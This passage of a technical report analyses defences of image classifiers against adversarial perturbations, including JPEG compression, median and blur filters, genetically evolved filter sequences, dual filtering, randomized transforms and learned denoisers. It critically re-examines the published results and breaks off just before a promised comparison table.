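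Independent pixel changes of up to 8 in either direction would almost entirely disappear from this block, because they give most patterns an amount of only about 5. A uniform rise of 8, however, gives the flat pattern an amount of 64, which JPEG divides by 40 and rounds from 1.6 to 2. The haze therefore comes out slightly stronger, as a rise of 10.

Real blocks contain texture, and noise that would vanish on its own may change how one of the photograph's amounts is rounded. Even so, the arithmetic suggests that JPEG should weaken many one-pixel attacks by someone unaware of it, at least where the speck lies in a smooth area. Morshed and colleagues include input transformations among the main families of defence against the attack. Only experiments can show whether a blotch of 18 levels still misleads the classifier where a speck of 127 did, and the answer will vary with the network and the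 position.

### Fewer levels, and the plainest picture that fits

Bit-depth reduction rounds every value to one of 2^b permitted levels, where b is the number of bits. Three bits give eight levels, about 36 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. A speck at 255 is already at a permitted level, so the filter doesn't change it.

Coarser colour removes a haze of 8 from some pixels and enlarges it in others. If the photograph's values are spread evenly, 78% of them round to the same level as they would without the haze. The other 22% cross a rounding boundary and come out 36 brighter. The average brightening is still 8, but it is concentrated in fewer pixels. How much this helps presumably depends on whether the classifier was responding to the average brightening or to its precise arrangement across the pixels.

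Total variation minimisation, which some papers call total variance minimisation, rebuilds the picture. It picks a random set S of pixels and looks for the image z that minimises

Σ_{i in S} (z_i − x_i)² + λ · Σ_{neighbours i, j} |z_i − z_j|

The first sum keeps z close to the chosen pixels. The second is the total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. *Preprocessing Pipelines including Block-Matching Convolutional Neural Network for Image Denoising* (Pawlicki and Choraś, 2021) describes the result as the simplest depiction of the chosen pixels.

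If a speck falls outside S, the filter replaces it with a value determined by its neighbours, and it vanishes. If it falls inside S and its four neighbours keep their values, the filter lowers it by 2λ, or to their level if that is a smaller drop. A uniform haze adds nothing to the second sum and survives, as it did with all the other filters. The attacker can't know in advance which pixels the draw will keep.

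*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018) compared total variation minimisation on ImageNet with JPEG, bit-depth reduction and image quilting, which reassembles a picture from small patches of other images. Total variation minimisation and quilting were very effective against attackers unaware of the transformations, especially when the network had also trained on transformed images. That extra training removes one advantage of using a filter, which is that the classifier can stay unchanged.

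### Evolved images behind five filters

A filter's effect depends so much on the type of noise that results for gradient attacks may not carry over to evolved perturbations. Chitic, Deridder and colleagues (2021) studied the evolutionary case directly in *Robustness of Adversarial Images against Filters*. Chitic's later doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives results for each photograph in what appears to be an expanded version of that study.

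Chitic attacked VGG16, a convolutional network with sixteen layers, trained on CIFAR-10. One photograph from each of the ten classes was evolved towards each of the nine other classes, which gave 90 attacked images. The attack was essentially the evolutionary algorithm from the comparison with BIM, with 160 candidates, at most 7,000 generations and a fitness function that slightly penalised distance from the original. A run succeeded when the score reached 0.95, so the network was confident in its errors. The attacker was unaware of the filters, because the search used only the bare network and Chitic applied the filters afterwards.

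Two of the five filters are new here. The inverse filter turns the picture into its negative. The unsharp mask subtracts a weighted, blurred copy from the picture and so strengthens fine detail. The fifth filter sharpens with the unsharp mask and then takes the median, in the hope of removing the noise without losing the detail. The blur, the median and the unsharp mask all used a filter size of 3. From Chitic's counts for each photograph one can work out where the images ended up:

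| Filter | Clean photographs still correct (of 10) | Attacked images: original class (of 90) | Attacked images: attacker's target | Attacked images: some other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 6 | 27 | 16 | 47 |
| Gaussian blur | 6 | 48 | 8 | 34 |
| Median | 9 | 71 | 3 | 16 |
| Unsharp mask | 9 | 3 | 86 | 1 |
| Unsharp mask, then median | 10 | 79 | 3 | 8 |

Robust accuracy was therefore 53% with the blur, 79% with the median and 88% with the combination. Unsurprisingly, the unsharp mask alone gave almost no protection, since it sharpens the noise along with the picture.

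Chitic reports a more favourable figure for the blur, with 16 of the 90 blurred images still adversarial. She counts an attacked image as an untargeted success only if its label differs from that of the filtered original. But 42 of the 90 had the wrong label, and this is the relevant number for a defender who needs the right answer. The gap comes from photographs that the network misclassified after blurring even without an attack.

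Those same photographs also explain most of the median's lead. The network no longer recognised four of the ten clean photographs after blurring, and attacked versions of those four account for 35 of the blur's 42 errors. Among photographs whose clean versions the network still recognised after filtering, the blur restored 47 of 54 attacked images (about 87%) and the median 70 of 81 (about 86%). On this evidence, the two filters were about equally good at neutralising evolved noise, and the blur did worse overall because it did more damage to the photographs themselves.

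These results come from attacked versions of only ten photographs. Two of them, a plane and a dog, accounted for 16 of the median filter's 19 errors. The network gave the plane a score of only 0.69 before any attack, and it misclassified the dog after median filtering even without an attack. The ranking of the filters could easily change with other photographs. The results are also limited to one small network and images of 32 × 32 pixels.

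### Using the change of label as an alarm

A filter that fails to restore the right label may still expose the attack. The defender classifies the image before and after filtering and raises an alarm if the labels differ. In Chitic's experiment, all 90 attacked images had the target label before filtering, and only three kept it after the median filter. The alarm would have caught the other 87 and gone off falsely on one of ten clean photographs. With the blur, it would have caught 82 and raised four false alarms. With the unsharp mask and median together, it would have caught 87 and raised no false alarms, though ten photographs are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

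Rajaratnam and colleagues (2018) applied the same approach to speech recognition. They tested audio compression, filtering and added noise as ways to detect a genetic attack on a classifier of short spoken commands, again with an attacker who hadn't taken these steps into account. One plausible reason the idea carries over to sound is that a perturbation fitted closely to one exact input may stop working after a small change, while a clearly spoken word usually remains recognisable.

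### Dense gradient noise is often harder to blur

Evolved noise may be unusually easy for a blur. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) tested two other kinds of dense noise on classifiers, with changes of up to 16/255 and any wrong label counting as a success. One kind came from a trained generator network and the other from I-FGSM, another name for the BIM attack described earlier. Both attackers were unaware of the blur. The figures are the share of attacked images that the blur rescued:

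| Blur strength σ | Generator network | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| 1.25 | 8.0% | 23.0% |

In Chitic's test, by contrast, the blur returned more than half of the attacked images to their original class. One likely reason is the noise spectrum, since BIM noise is mainly low-frequency and evolved noise is close to white. The experiments differ in other ways too. The budget of 16/255 was generous, and a blur of a given width removes more from a tiny image than from a large one. These figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

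The size of the noise matters for JPEG as well. Gu, in *Robustness of Face Recognition Adversarial Based on Image Denoising*, a review from 2025, reproduces results by Shin and Song for an ImageNet-style classifier that got 70.7% of clean images right. The attack was again I-FGSM, in its plain form, which makes no allowance for compression:

| JPEG quality | Accuracy, changes up to 1/255 | Accuracy, changes up to 3/255 |
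|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 75 | 34.6% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 47.4% | 30.4% |
| 25 | 52.0% | 44.2% |

Gu's copy mixes percentages and fractions in some other rows, so these numbers are best read as approximate. The trend is still plausible, because larger noise more often gets through the rounding and the defender has to compress harder to stop it.

Shaham and colleagues compared JPEG with several other filters on 1,000 images from a 2017 security competition. When the attacker knew the network's gradients but not the filter, JPEG matched or beat the others in most cases. They also tested perturbations built on one network against another, again with the attacker unaware of any filter. Small perturbations did little harm to the second network even without a filter, and none of the filters helped against them.

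### The cost on clean images

A filter runs on every input, and in most systems nearly all inputs are probably harmless. Shaham and colleagues measured what their filters cost on unattacked images with two standard networks, without retraining either:

| Filter | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Soft-thresholding | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| JPEG, quality 23 | 88.3% | 91.2% |
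| Low-pass filter | 85.5% | 89.0% |

A low-pass filter suppresses high frequencies across the whole picture, much as a blur does. Soft-thresholding splits the picture into small local waves (wavelets), reduces the size of each wave by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. Shaham and colleagues chose each filter's settings for the best defence against an unaware attacker, so milder settings would have reduced accuracy on clean images less but also protected less. JPEG nearly tripled Inception-v3's error rate on clean images, from 4.4% to 11.7%. The bilateral filter of Stalder and colleagues lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 5.5 percentage points.

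Reports conflict on whether the median filter harms accuracy on clean images. The competition entrant reports no loss, whereas the filter made Chitic's network misclassify one photograph in ten. Image size may explain the difference. A 3 × 3 window covers almost 1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.01% of one with 299 × 299 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers. Chitic remarks that the median, despite its reputation, doesn't really preserve edges in images as small as hers. The entrant also placed the filter in front of several adversarially trained networks, which may tolerate such changes better.

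Since each filter leaves some kind of noise behind, a defender might apply several in a row. Pawlicki and Choraś tried this on photographs of 14 people, using a gradient attack designed against the classifier without the filters. Their longest sequence combined JPEG compression, added noise, smoothing, total variation minimisation and a trained denoiser. It worked better than no defence but worse than the denoiser alone. They attribute this to distortion that builds up with each step. After many trials, they found that some shorter combinations worked better than the full sequence.

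## Choosing a sequence of filters by genetic search

Pawlicki and Choraś found their better combinations of filters by trial and error. A genetic algorithm can automate this search, with sequences of filters as its candidates. Gupta, Akhtar and Dasgupta built such a search in *Determining Sequence of Image Processing Technique (IPT) to Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2020), and two of them later extended it into a larger scheme called dual filtering.

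This line of work mostly detects and rejects attacked images rather than trying to restore them. The filtered copy is used only for detection, and an image that passes goes to the classifier unfiltered. The system therefore computes f(x), not f(g(x)), so an attacked image that the detector misses reaches the classifier with its whole perturbation.

### What the search rewards

The detector runs the input x through a filter sequence g and takes the absolute difference between the original and the result, |x − g(x)|, called the difference image. With a median filter, a single pixel of 255 on a flat patch of 100 leaves a difference of 155 at that pixel, while a uniform haze leaves none. Filtering also changes the texture in clean photographs, so the search looks for a sequence that produces clearly different difference images for clean and attacked inputs.

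In such a sequence, a step that exaggerates the noise can expose it just as well as one that removes it. Sharpening alone did almost nothing to restore Chitic's images, yet it appears in four of the five sequences that Gupta and colleagues list for standard attacks on CIFAR-10.

Each step has a short binary code. For MNIST, 01 is adaptive smoothing (which preserves edges), 10 is bilateral smoothing, 11 adds random noise and 00 does nothing, so the string 111100 adds noise twice and then does nothing. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the codes have three bits and also cover thinning, pixelation, blur and sharpening. The algorithm tests every candidate string on a set of attacked images and a set of clean ones, keeps the better half, recombines pairs by two-point crossover and flips bits with a probability of 0.05.

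Fitness combines five measures of how far apart the two sets of difference images are. All of them use histograms, which count the pixels at each brightness:

- the gap between the two average histogram values
- the Euclidean distance between the histograms
- their cross-entropy, which is high when one distribution predicts the other badly
- the same cross-entropy after fitting a bell curve to each histogram
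- the reciprocal of a classification loss

Each measure's weight is its size divided by the sum of the other four, so the measure that already separates the sets best counts most. The first measure is hard to reproduce. Gupta and colleagues define it as the average height of the histogram, but that is the number of pixels divided by the number of brightness levels, which is the same for every image of a given size. They presumably used something else, perhaps the average brightness.

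The task also probably did not need a genetic algorithm. The paper puts the number of sequences of up to eight steps, drawn from four techniques, at 24,684,612, but the correct figure is 87,380. The MNIST sequences it reports have only three steps of two bits each, so a defender could test all 64 possible strings. The four-step CIFAR-10 sequences allow 4,096 strings.

### Detection rates

The training attacks were FGSM (a single gradient step), BIM, MBIM and PGD (several gradient steps), JSMA (which uses gradients to choose a few pixels), DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW), HopSkipJump and Local Search. None of them is evolutionary, though HopSkipJump and Local Search come closest because they don't use the network's gradients.

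Gupta and colleagues made at least 250 attacked images per attack, used 75% of them in the search and tested on the rest, with an equal number of clean images. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are right with the share of attacks caught. The table compares sequences evolved for each attack with sequences evolved on FGSM alone:

| Attack | MNIST: own sequence | MNIST: FGSM sequence | CIFAR-10: own sequence | CIFAR-10: FGSM sequence |
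|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| JSMA | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| CW | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.97 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Local Search | – | – | 0.75 | – |

On a test set that is half clean and half attacked, a detector that flags every image scores 0.67. The FGSM sequences score much lower on DeepFool and CW. They generalise well only to attacks that build their noise in nearly the same way, so there is little reason to expect them to catch evolved noise. Even a sequence chosen specifically for Local Search scored only 0.75. On ImageNet, the scores were 0.86 for FGSM and 0.79 for JSMA.

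Two choices in the test probably inflate the scores. Gupta and colleagues discarded attacked images that stopped working once their pixel values were rounded for saving. That is fair for attacks that arrive as image files, but it removes the faintest perturbations. The test set was also split evenly between clean and attacked images, which understates the share of alarms that would be false when attacks are rare. If a detector catches 94% of attacks on such a set and 94% of its alarms are correct, it flags 6% of clean images. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, that means about 60 false alarms for each correct one.

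Using several sequences covers more attacks, but each brings its own false alarms. One sequence against all attack types reached an accuracy of 80%, three reached 90% and six reached 98%, while F1 with six was only 90%. (Those last two figures can both be right only if most images in that test were clean.)

### Dual filtering

Dasgupta and Gupta (2022), in *Dual-filtering (DF) schemes for learning systems to prevent adversarial attacks*, put one check before the classifier and another after it. Gupta's doctoral thesis, *Robust filtering schemes for machine learning systems to defend Adversarial Attacks* (2021), describes the genetic search in more detail.

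Each filter in the sequence is now applied to the original image, not to the output of the previous filter. For each filter, the defender records the range of values that clean images produce, such as the signal-to-noise ratio of the difference image. If an input's value falls outside that range, the filter raises an alarm. Otherwise, the defender applies the next filter.

Gupta gives an example with 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images. Four filters applied in sequence catch 220, 110, 200 and 220 of the attacked images, leaving 250 undetected. They also wrongly flag 5, 15, 10 and 10 clean images, 40 in total. The sequence's F1 score is 0.84.

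The search has 17 filters to choose from and balances F1, running time and the number of different filter families in the sequence, with a penalty for length. The order of the filters affects only the time. If filter i takes time T_i and catches a share P_i of the attacked images that reach it, the expected time for an attacked image is

T₁ + (1 − P₁)T₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)T₃ + …

A good order therefore saves time on attacked images. A clean image normally has to pass every filter regardless of the order, so the saving is small when attacks are rare.

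Diversity has a clearer benefit. When the search considered detection alone, F1 on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.90 during the search to 0.72 on new images. With diversity as a second objective, it fell from 0.88 to 0.83. However, a random forest, an ordinary classifier made of many decision trees, had a 99% detection rate using the same filter measurements, compared with 98% for the evolved sequences. Gupta objects that an attacker could fool the random forest too, but the same is true of a set of fixed ranges.

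The second check uses the classifier's answer. If a perturbed 7 is labelled "0", it probably still looks much more like a 7, so an outlier detector trained only on clean zeros may reject it. Dasgupta and Gupta suggest combining three such detectors and picking one at random for each input. On images that a network had wrongly labelled "0", the three scored 0.88, 0.55 and 0.41 against HopSkipJump. Picking evenly at random makes the choice unpredictable but averages 0.61, well below the best detector.

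Dasgupta and Gupta report an average accuracy of 99% for the whole framework, including 98% for JSMA on CIFAR-10. Another table in the same paper gives detection rates of only 70% to 76% for JSMA on four CIFAR-10 classes, and it's unclear how to reconcile these with the 98% figure.

### The argument from hidden and changing filters

All three works rely on the attacker not knowing which sequence will process the image. Gupta and colleagues evolved 40 sequences. They estimate that these form more than 50,000 usable sets, and that an attacker has a 1 in 50,000 chance of guessing the right one. In his thesis, Gupta instead counts the 40 sequences, which gives a chance of 1 in 40, and concludes that a successful adaptive attack would be computationally impossible.

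Drawing a filter sequence at random for each input fits Kerckhoffs' principle better than keeping one fixed filter secret, because an attacker who knows the whole library still doesn't know which sequence will be drawn next. It also protects against a perturbation tuned to a single sequence. If the defender has three equally likely sequences, one with filters 1 and 2, one with 3 and 4, and one with 1 and 4, an image that evades only filters 1 and 2 gets through a third of the time.

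But an image that evades all four filters always gets through, so the attacker doesn't have to guess anything. In dual filtering, a perturbation that stays within the clean range of all 17 input filters passes every sequence built from them. The attacker has to satisfy 17 conditions, even if the filters allow many thousands of combinations, and must also get past the outlier detectors. That may be difficult or may take a larger perturbation, in which case the variety of filters has helped, but the odds of guessing a sequence don't measure how much.

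Even against a perturbation tuned to one sequence, a 1 in 40 chance of success per attempt is weak protection if the attacker can try again. An attacker who submits the same image 40 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the operator reacts to the alarms. An attacker can also learn about the whole set by averaging over repeated queries.

The sequences overlap as well. Of the twelve that Gupta lists for MNIST, six have an F1 above 0.96 and the other six score below 0.80. Five of the top six contain filter 11 and four also contain filter 5, both of which are edge detectors. Gupta noticed that a few filters dominated and that an attacker could guess them, so he added a "drop-off" step. Whenever the search settles, it saves the best sequences in a pool, removes their most common filters from the remaining candidates and continues. At run time the defender draws one sequence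 from each of three pools. Drop-off makes the sequences differ more, but an image that evades the whole library still passes.

Dasgupta and Gupta also retrain the outlier detectors on recent inputs, which should make their boundaries harder to map. An attacker could exploit the retraining by feeding in misleading inputs, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test first compares the latest inputs with the overall distribution. The usual rule raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds 1.22/√n for n inputs. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round.) At that threshold, about one in ten harmless batches would trigger the alarm. The test might detect thousands of near-identical queries from an evolutionary attack, though an attacker could spread them among ordinary traffic.

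Other researchers have tested random filters harder, using a related defence called Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains that BaRT randomly chooses image transformations from ten groups, along with their order and settings, and gives the transformed image to the classifier. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), BaRT was a response to EOT, an attack that averages over many random draws. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, which was supposed to make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for them all.

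BaRT's designers claimed a robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), this result was too optimistic because the attack they tested it with relied on approximate gradients that didn't work well. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites a robust accuracy of 29% on CIFAR-10 against a white-box attack designed for BaRT, and counts it among the few defences to survive such attacks. Even so, 29% is far lower than one would expect from the number of possible sequences. The survey part of *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) describes randomised defences in general as effective against black-box attackers but not against white-box ones.

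### How the designers tested adaptive attackers

Gupta and colleagues tested a single sequence of blur, adaptive smoothing and pixelation against one kind of adaptive attack, BPDA, which replaces steps that have no useful gradient with a smooth stand-in. With PGD as the underlying attack, F1 fell only from 0.93 to 0.91 on MNIST and from 0.91 to 0.89 on CIFAR-10. They state that other sequences easily detected these images, but they give scores only for the targeted sequence.

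The drop may be small only because the attack had the wrong objective. By their description, they treated the filter sequence as part of the defended model and generated new perturbations against that. But the classifier in their system receives the unfiltered image, so an adaptive attacker needs both f(x + d) to be wrong and the difference image to look clean. They don't mention anything in the attack that rewards a clean-looking difference image. When Carlini and Wagner targeted a network together with its detector, their attack succeeded every time.

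There are no results for dual filtering against an adaptive attack. Dasgupta and Gupta report that they tried to build a BPDA attack on it and failed, yet elsewhere they call an adaptive attack on their defence "impossible". The designers' failure to break their own defence is weak evidence that it is robust, especially since they give no details of the attempt. An attacker also doesn't need BPDA if the system reveals whether it accepted an image, because an evolutionary search could use that feedback directly. Dasgupta and Gupta describe the one-pixel attack in an appendix, but they didn't run it or any other evolutionary attack against their filters.

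## Denoisers trained to recognise and remove the noise

The genetic search of Gupta and colleagues can only arrange filters that somebody has already designed. A denoiser learns its own filter from examples. The defender takes clean images x, adds perturbations d and adjusts the weights w of a network g until its output comes close to the original:

minimise over w: the average over (x, d) of ‖g_w(x + d) − x‖

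In their simplest denoiser, Liao and colleagues measured the distance as the sum of the absolute differences between pixels, while others square the differences. Either way, the objective averages only over perturbations that the defender has collected in advance. Unlike adversarial training, this training does not include a search at every step for a new worst case against the current network.

### What the network learns depends on the noise

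With squared differences, and noise that doesn't depend on the image, one can say exactly what a perfectly trained network would do. For an input z, it would return a weighted average of all the clean images that z might have come from. The weight of each candidate x is proportional to

P(x) × P(d = z − x)

The first factor is how common such an image is, and the second is how common the perturbation is that would turn it into z. So the network has to learn what both photographs and the training noise look like. What it has to learn about the noise changes with every choice of d.

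How a denoiser treats a pixel of 255 in an area where all the others are 100 depends on its training noise. If that noise consisted of isolated bright specks, a clean value of 100 plus a speck of 155 is a likely explanation, and the network returns something near 100. If no training perturbation changed a value by more than 8, the clean value must have been at least 247, and an ideal network leaves the speck almost untouched. Real networks may happen to do better on unfamiliar noise, but this training does not optimise them for it.

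The strength of the training noise also matters. Suppose the pixels of a textured surface typically differ from their local average by 10 levels, and the training noise adds independent changes of typically 5 levels, both with bell-shaped distributions. The best filter for this noise keeps 10²/(10² + 5²), or 80%, of each difference from the average. If an attacker adds noise of typically 20 levels, the filter still keeps 80%, when it should keep only 20%. On a clean image, it removes 20% of each real difference. Including some clean images in the training set, with d = 0, reduces that damage.

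### Where to get the training noise

The most direct way to get training examples is to run the attack itself, but evolutionary attacks are slow. At GenAttack's median of 804 queries per CIFAR-10 image, attacking 50,000 images takes about 40 million evaluations of the classifier. A gradient attack with 40 steps needs two million steps for the same set, though each step also requires computing a gradient. This is probably one reason most of the denoisers below learned from gradient attacks.

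Synthetic noise takes almost no computation to generate. Using the measurements of Chitic and colleagues, a defender could imitate dense evolved noise quite closely by leaving about 9% of the values unchanged and altering the rest by independent random amounts, spread evenly over the range the budget allows. Such noise is generated without using the classifier, so a denoiser trained on it can't learn which changes mislead the classifier, but this may matter little with noise this irregular.

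A defender can also train on several attacks together. With squared differences, the ideal filter is then

g*(z) = Σ_k P(k | z) · g*_k(z)

where g*_k is the ideal filter for attack k alone, and P(k | z) is the probability that z came from attack k. In effect, the network guesses the attack and applies the matching filter. An attack from outside the training set gets the filter for whichever known attack it most resembles, which may or may not suit it.

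### Repairing single pixels

The Patch Selection Denoiser, published in 2019, defends against attacks on one or a few pixels. Its designers trained a deep residual network on images with random impulse noise (randomly chosen pixels replaced by random values), not on evolved pixels. They could make as many noisy versions as they wanted from a small number of images.

At run time the method works like this:

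1. Run the whole image through the denoiser.
2. Slide a window over the image and compare each patch with the same patch in the denoised version.
3. In each patch, count the pixels whose absolute difference is large.
4. If the count exceeds a threshold, replace the patch with its denoised version. Leave all other patches as they were.

Suppose a difference of more than 60 counts as large. The denoiser changes the speck of 255 on an area of 100 to about 100, a difference of about 155, so the method replaces its patch. In a patch of ordinary grass, the denoiser may blur the blades by 10 or 20 levels, but no difference reaches 60, so the method keeps the original patch. The classifier therefore receives the denoiser's blurring only in the few patches that were replaced. Since an attack on one pixel may leave just one large difference, a single such pixel must be enough to trigger a replacement,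 but then a glint on a car window could trigger one too.

On CIFAR-10, the designers report that the method defended against 98.6% of one-pixel attacks, 98.0% of three-pixel attacks and 97.8% of five-pixel attacks. It also defended against 98.9% of attacks by JSMA, which uses gradients to choose its pixels. The denoiser had not been trained on evolved pixels or pixels chosen by gradient, and it handled both about equally well. That fits the view that a filter's success depends on what the perturbation looks like, here a few isolated specks, and very little on how the attacker found it.

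The same design gives no protection against dense noise. If every pixel changes by at most 8, even a perfect denoiser's output differs from its input by at most 8, so no patch looks suspicious and the noise stays in the picture. In the example above, a speck that differs from its surroundings by 50 also gets through. The reported rates appear to be for attackers who chose their pixels without the denoiser in place, so we can't tell from them how often an attack with a fainter speck would succeed.

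It is also unclear how much the method harms clean images. Its designers found almost no side effects, but Morshed and colleagues list altered image quality as a limitation and preserved clean images as a notable result in the same row of a table. They also point out that defences of this kind depend heavily on CIFAR-10, whose tiny images make altered pixels easier to isolate. Among the alternatives they review, a three-stage reconstruction method reaches 92% accuracy, and an image recovery method for small devices restores 98.7% but has a setting the defender must tune by hand.

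### Training without clean images

The Patch Selection Denoiser is trained with Noise2Noise, a method in which the network learns to predict one noisy copy of an image, x + d₂, from another, x + d₁. This can work as well as training the network to predict the clean original.

Suppose the clean value of a pixel is 100 and its value in four noisy targets is 92, 108, 97 and 103. The network can't predict the noise in each target, so it has to settle on one value for all four. The value with the smallest total squared error is their mean, which is 100. For whole images, the training error splits into three parts:

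average of ‖g(x + d₁) − x − d₂‖² = average of ‖g(x + d₁) − x‖² − 2 × average of (g(x + d₁) − x) · d₂ + average of ‖d₂‖²

The first term on the right is the error against the clean image. The middle term is zero if d₂ averages to zero and is independent of d₁ for any given image. The last term doesn't depend on the network. So the same network minimises both errors, although training on noisy targets usually needs more examples.

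Impulse noise breaks one of these conditions, because it doesn't average to zero. If 30% of the pixels take a random value between 0 and 255, a pixel that should be 20 has an average target of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 127.5, or about 52. A pixel that should be 230 has an average target of about 199. A network trained with squared error would therefore make dark areas lighter and light areas darker.

Absolute error avoids this, because the value that minimises it is the median. As long as fewer than half of the targets are corrupted, the median is the true value, 20. If more than half are corrupted, the defender needs a loss that favours the most frequent value, which is usually still the true one because the corrupted targets are scattered over 256 levels.

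Noise2Noise is most useful when nobody has a clean original, as in some medical scans. Defenders who add the impulse noise themselves already have the originals, so the method helps them little unless those images are noisy too.

It might seem natural to train the same way on an evolutionary attack, with two independent runs on one image as input and target. This fails if successful runs have something in common. The small example of GenAttack earlier in the report shows why. There, the classifier says "dog" when d₁ + d₂ − d₃ − d₄, the changes to the top row minus those to the bottom row, comes to more than 0.3. Two successful runs might end with these perturbations:

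| | Changes to the four pixels | Top row minus bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | +0.10, +0.08, −0.06, −0.09 | 0.33 |
| Run 2 | +0.07, +0.09, −0.10, −0.08 | 0.34 |
| Average | +0.085, +0.085, −0.08, −0.085 | 0.335 |

The average of any number of successful runs also fools this classifier, because an average of numbers above 0.3 is also above 0.3. A network that learns the mean of its targets would therefore remove the random differences between the runs and keep the part that fools the classifier. Real classifiers are more complex, and nobody seems to have measured how much separate evolutionary runs on one photograph have in common. But a defender who has run the attack already has the clean image and can avoid the problem by using it as the target.

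### Why a small residue can still fool the classifier

Even with clean targets, a denoiser that scores well on the pixel measure may protect the classifier badly. Huang, Guo and colleagues explain in *AdvFilter* (2021) that small residues of adversarial noise grow from layer to layer and lead to the wrong label. Liao and colleagues built their main defence, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), to deal with this amplification.

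Small errors left by a denoiser can add up to a large change inside the classifier. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that raising or lowering each value shifts some number inside the classifier by 0.01 times the change, and that the denoiser leaves an error of 0.002 in every value, about half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel and shift the number by about 0.008. If they all have the sign the attacker wanted, they shift it by about 3, even though the pixel loss is the same in both cases. A deep network has many layers in which errors can add up like this.

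HGD therefore compares what the classifier computes from the two images. For a chosen layer l of the classifier, the loss is

‖f_l(x) − f_l(g(x + d))‖

where f_l is the output of that layer. The defender keeps the classifier's weights fixed and adjusts only those of the denoiser. An error of 0.002 per pixel now costs a lot if it shifts the classifier's features and almost nothing if it cancels out.

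Bhambri and colleagues describe three versions. The first compares the output of the topmost convolutional layer, the second compares the logits (the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities), and the third uses the classifier's ordinary classification loss on the denoised image. The third normally requires labelled images, whereas the first two need only pairs of clean and attacked images.

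The denoiser is a U-Net. An ordinary denoising autoencoder compresses the image into a smaller representation and rebuilds it, which worked on MNIST digits but is difficult for detailed photographs. A U-Net adds direct links between the early and late layers, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the compressed representation.

A denoiser guided by features is trained to suit one particular classifier and may leave noise in the picture that does not affect that classifier. It also learns which errors matter from only the perturbations in its training set, and the gradient attack that broke HGD searched for new perturbations.

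### A separate filter for every pixel

HGD's network predicts the noise and subtracts it. Huang and colleagues argue that it should predict a filter instead. For each pixel p, their network outputs a small grid of weights k_p, and the new value is a weighted sum of the surrounding pixels:

g(z)_p = Σ_q k_p(q) · z_{p+q}

A 3 × 3 grid and three colour channels give 27 weights per pixel. On a flat wall the network can assign nine equal weights, which reduces independent noise to about a third. Beside an edge it can give all the weight to pixels on the same side, much like a bilateral filter with learned weights. This should be an advantage against noise as irregular as the evolved kind, because the network only has to recognise a flat area, whereas a network that subtracts noise has to predict the right value at every pixel.

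To compare the two designs, Huang and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet pictures with PGD, using 40 steps and twelve different strengths. They trained each design once with the pixel loss and once with the feature loss. The attacks targeted the bare classifier, a ResNet-50. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and the first two rows use pictures from the 2017 security competition. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

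| Pictures and L∞ budget | No filter | Subtract, pixel loss | Subtract, feature loss | Filter, pixel loss | Filter, feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, 0.001 | 26.8 | 29.5 | 53.2 | 48.4 | 54.9 |
| Competition, 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 43.7 | 42.3 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 33.8 | 34.5 | 51.1 | 55.3 | 86.9 |

The feature loss clearly helps a subtracting network on two of the three sets, which supports the reasoning behind HGD. The filtering design does even better in most rows. But the gains in the first row have little practical value, because a budget of 0.001 is a quarter of one brightness step, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round away the whole perturbation.

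The second row is harder to explain. A network that subtracts noise and learns from the feature loss is essentially HGD, which reached 75.2% in its designers' own test but only 0.2% here, even though the perturbation budget was smaller. Part of the reason may be that Huang and colleagues attacked with 40 gradient steps, far more than in the earlier test. Their training noise may also have contributed. Its twelve strengths ranged from 0.0001 to 0.5, which is half the brightness range, and the large errors on the noisiest images probably dominated the pixel loss and perhaps the feature loss too.

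Huang and colleagues found that results depended on the strength of the training noise. The final version of AdvFilter therefore filters for different strengths and uses a module to determine how to merge the results. This makes the filter less dependent on one setting, though all of its training noise still comes from a single attack.

### Features that different attacks share

*Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021) presents a denoiser designed for unfamiliar attacks, the adversarial noise removing network (ARN). Its encoder turns the image into a set of features, and its decoder rebuilds a clean image from them. During training, a second network classifies the attack from the features alone, and the encoder is trained to make every attack in the training set look equally likely to that network. The features must still retain the image's content,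 because the decoder needs it to rebuild the image.

Features that look alike under two known attacks may still look different under a third. The training therefore also pushes the features from every known attack towards the same bell-shaped distribution, in the hope that features from new attacks will follow it too. The decoder learns from the squared pixel error and from another network trained to tell rebuilt images from real ones. Squared error alone tends to give blurry textures, which can themselves mislead the classifier.

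The table shows error rates for HGD and ARN when both were trained on clean images and on targeted and untargeted PGD. Without a denoiser, every attack listed fooled the classifier every time.

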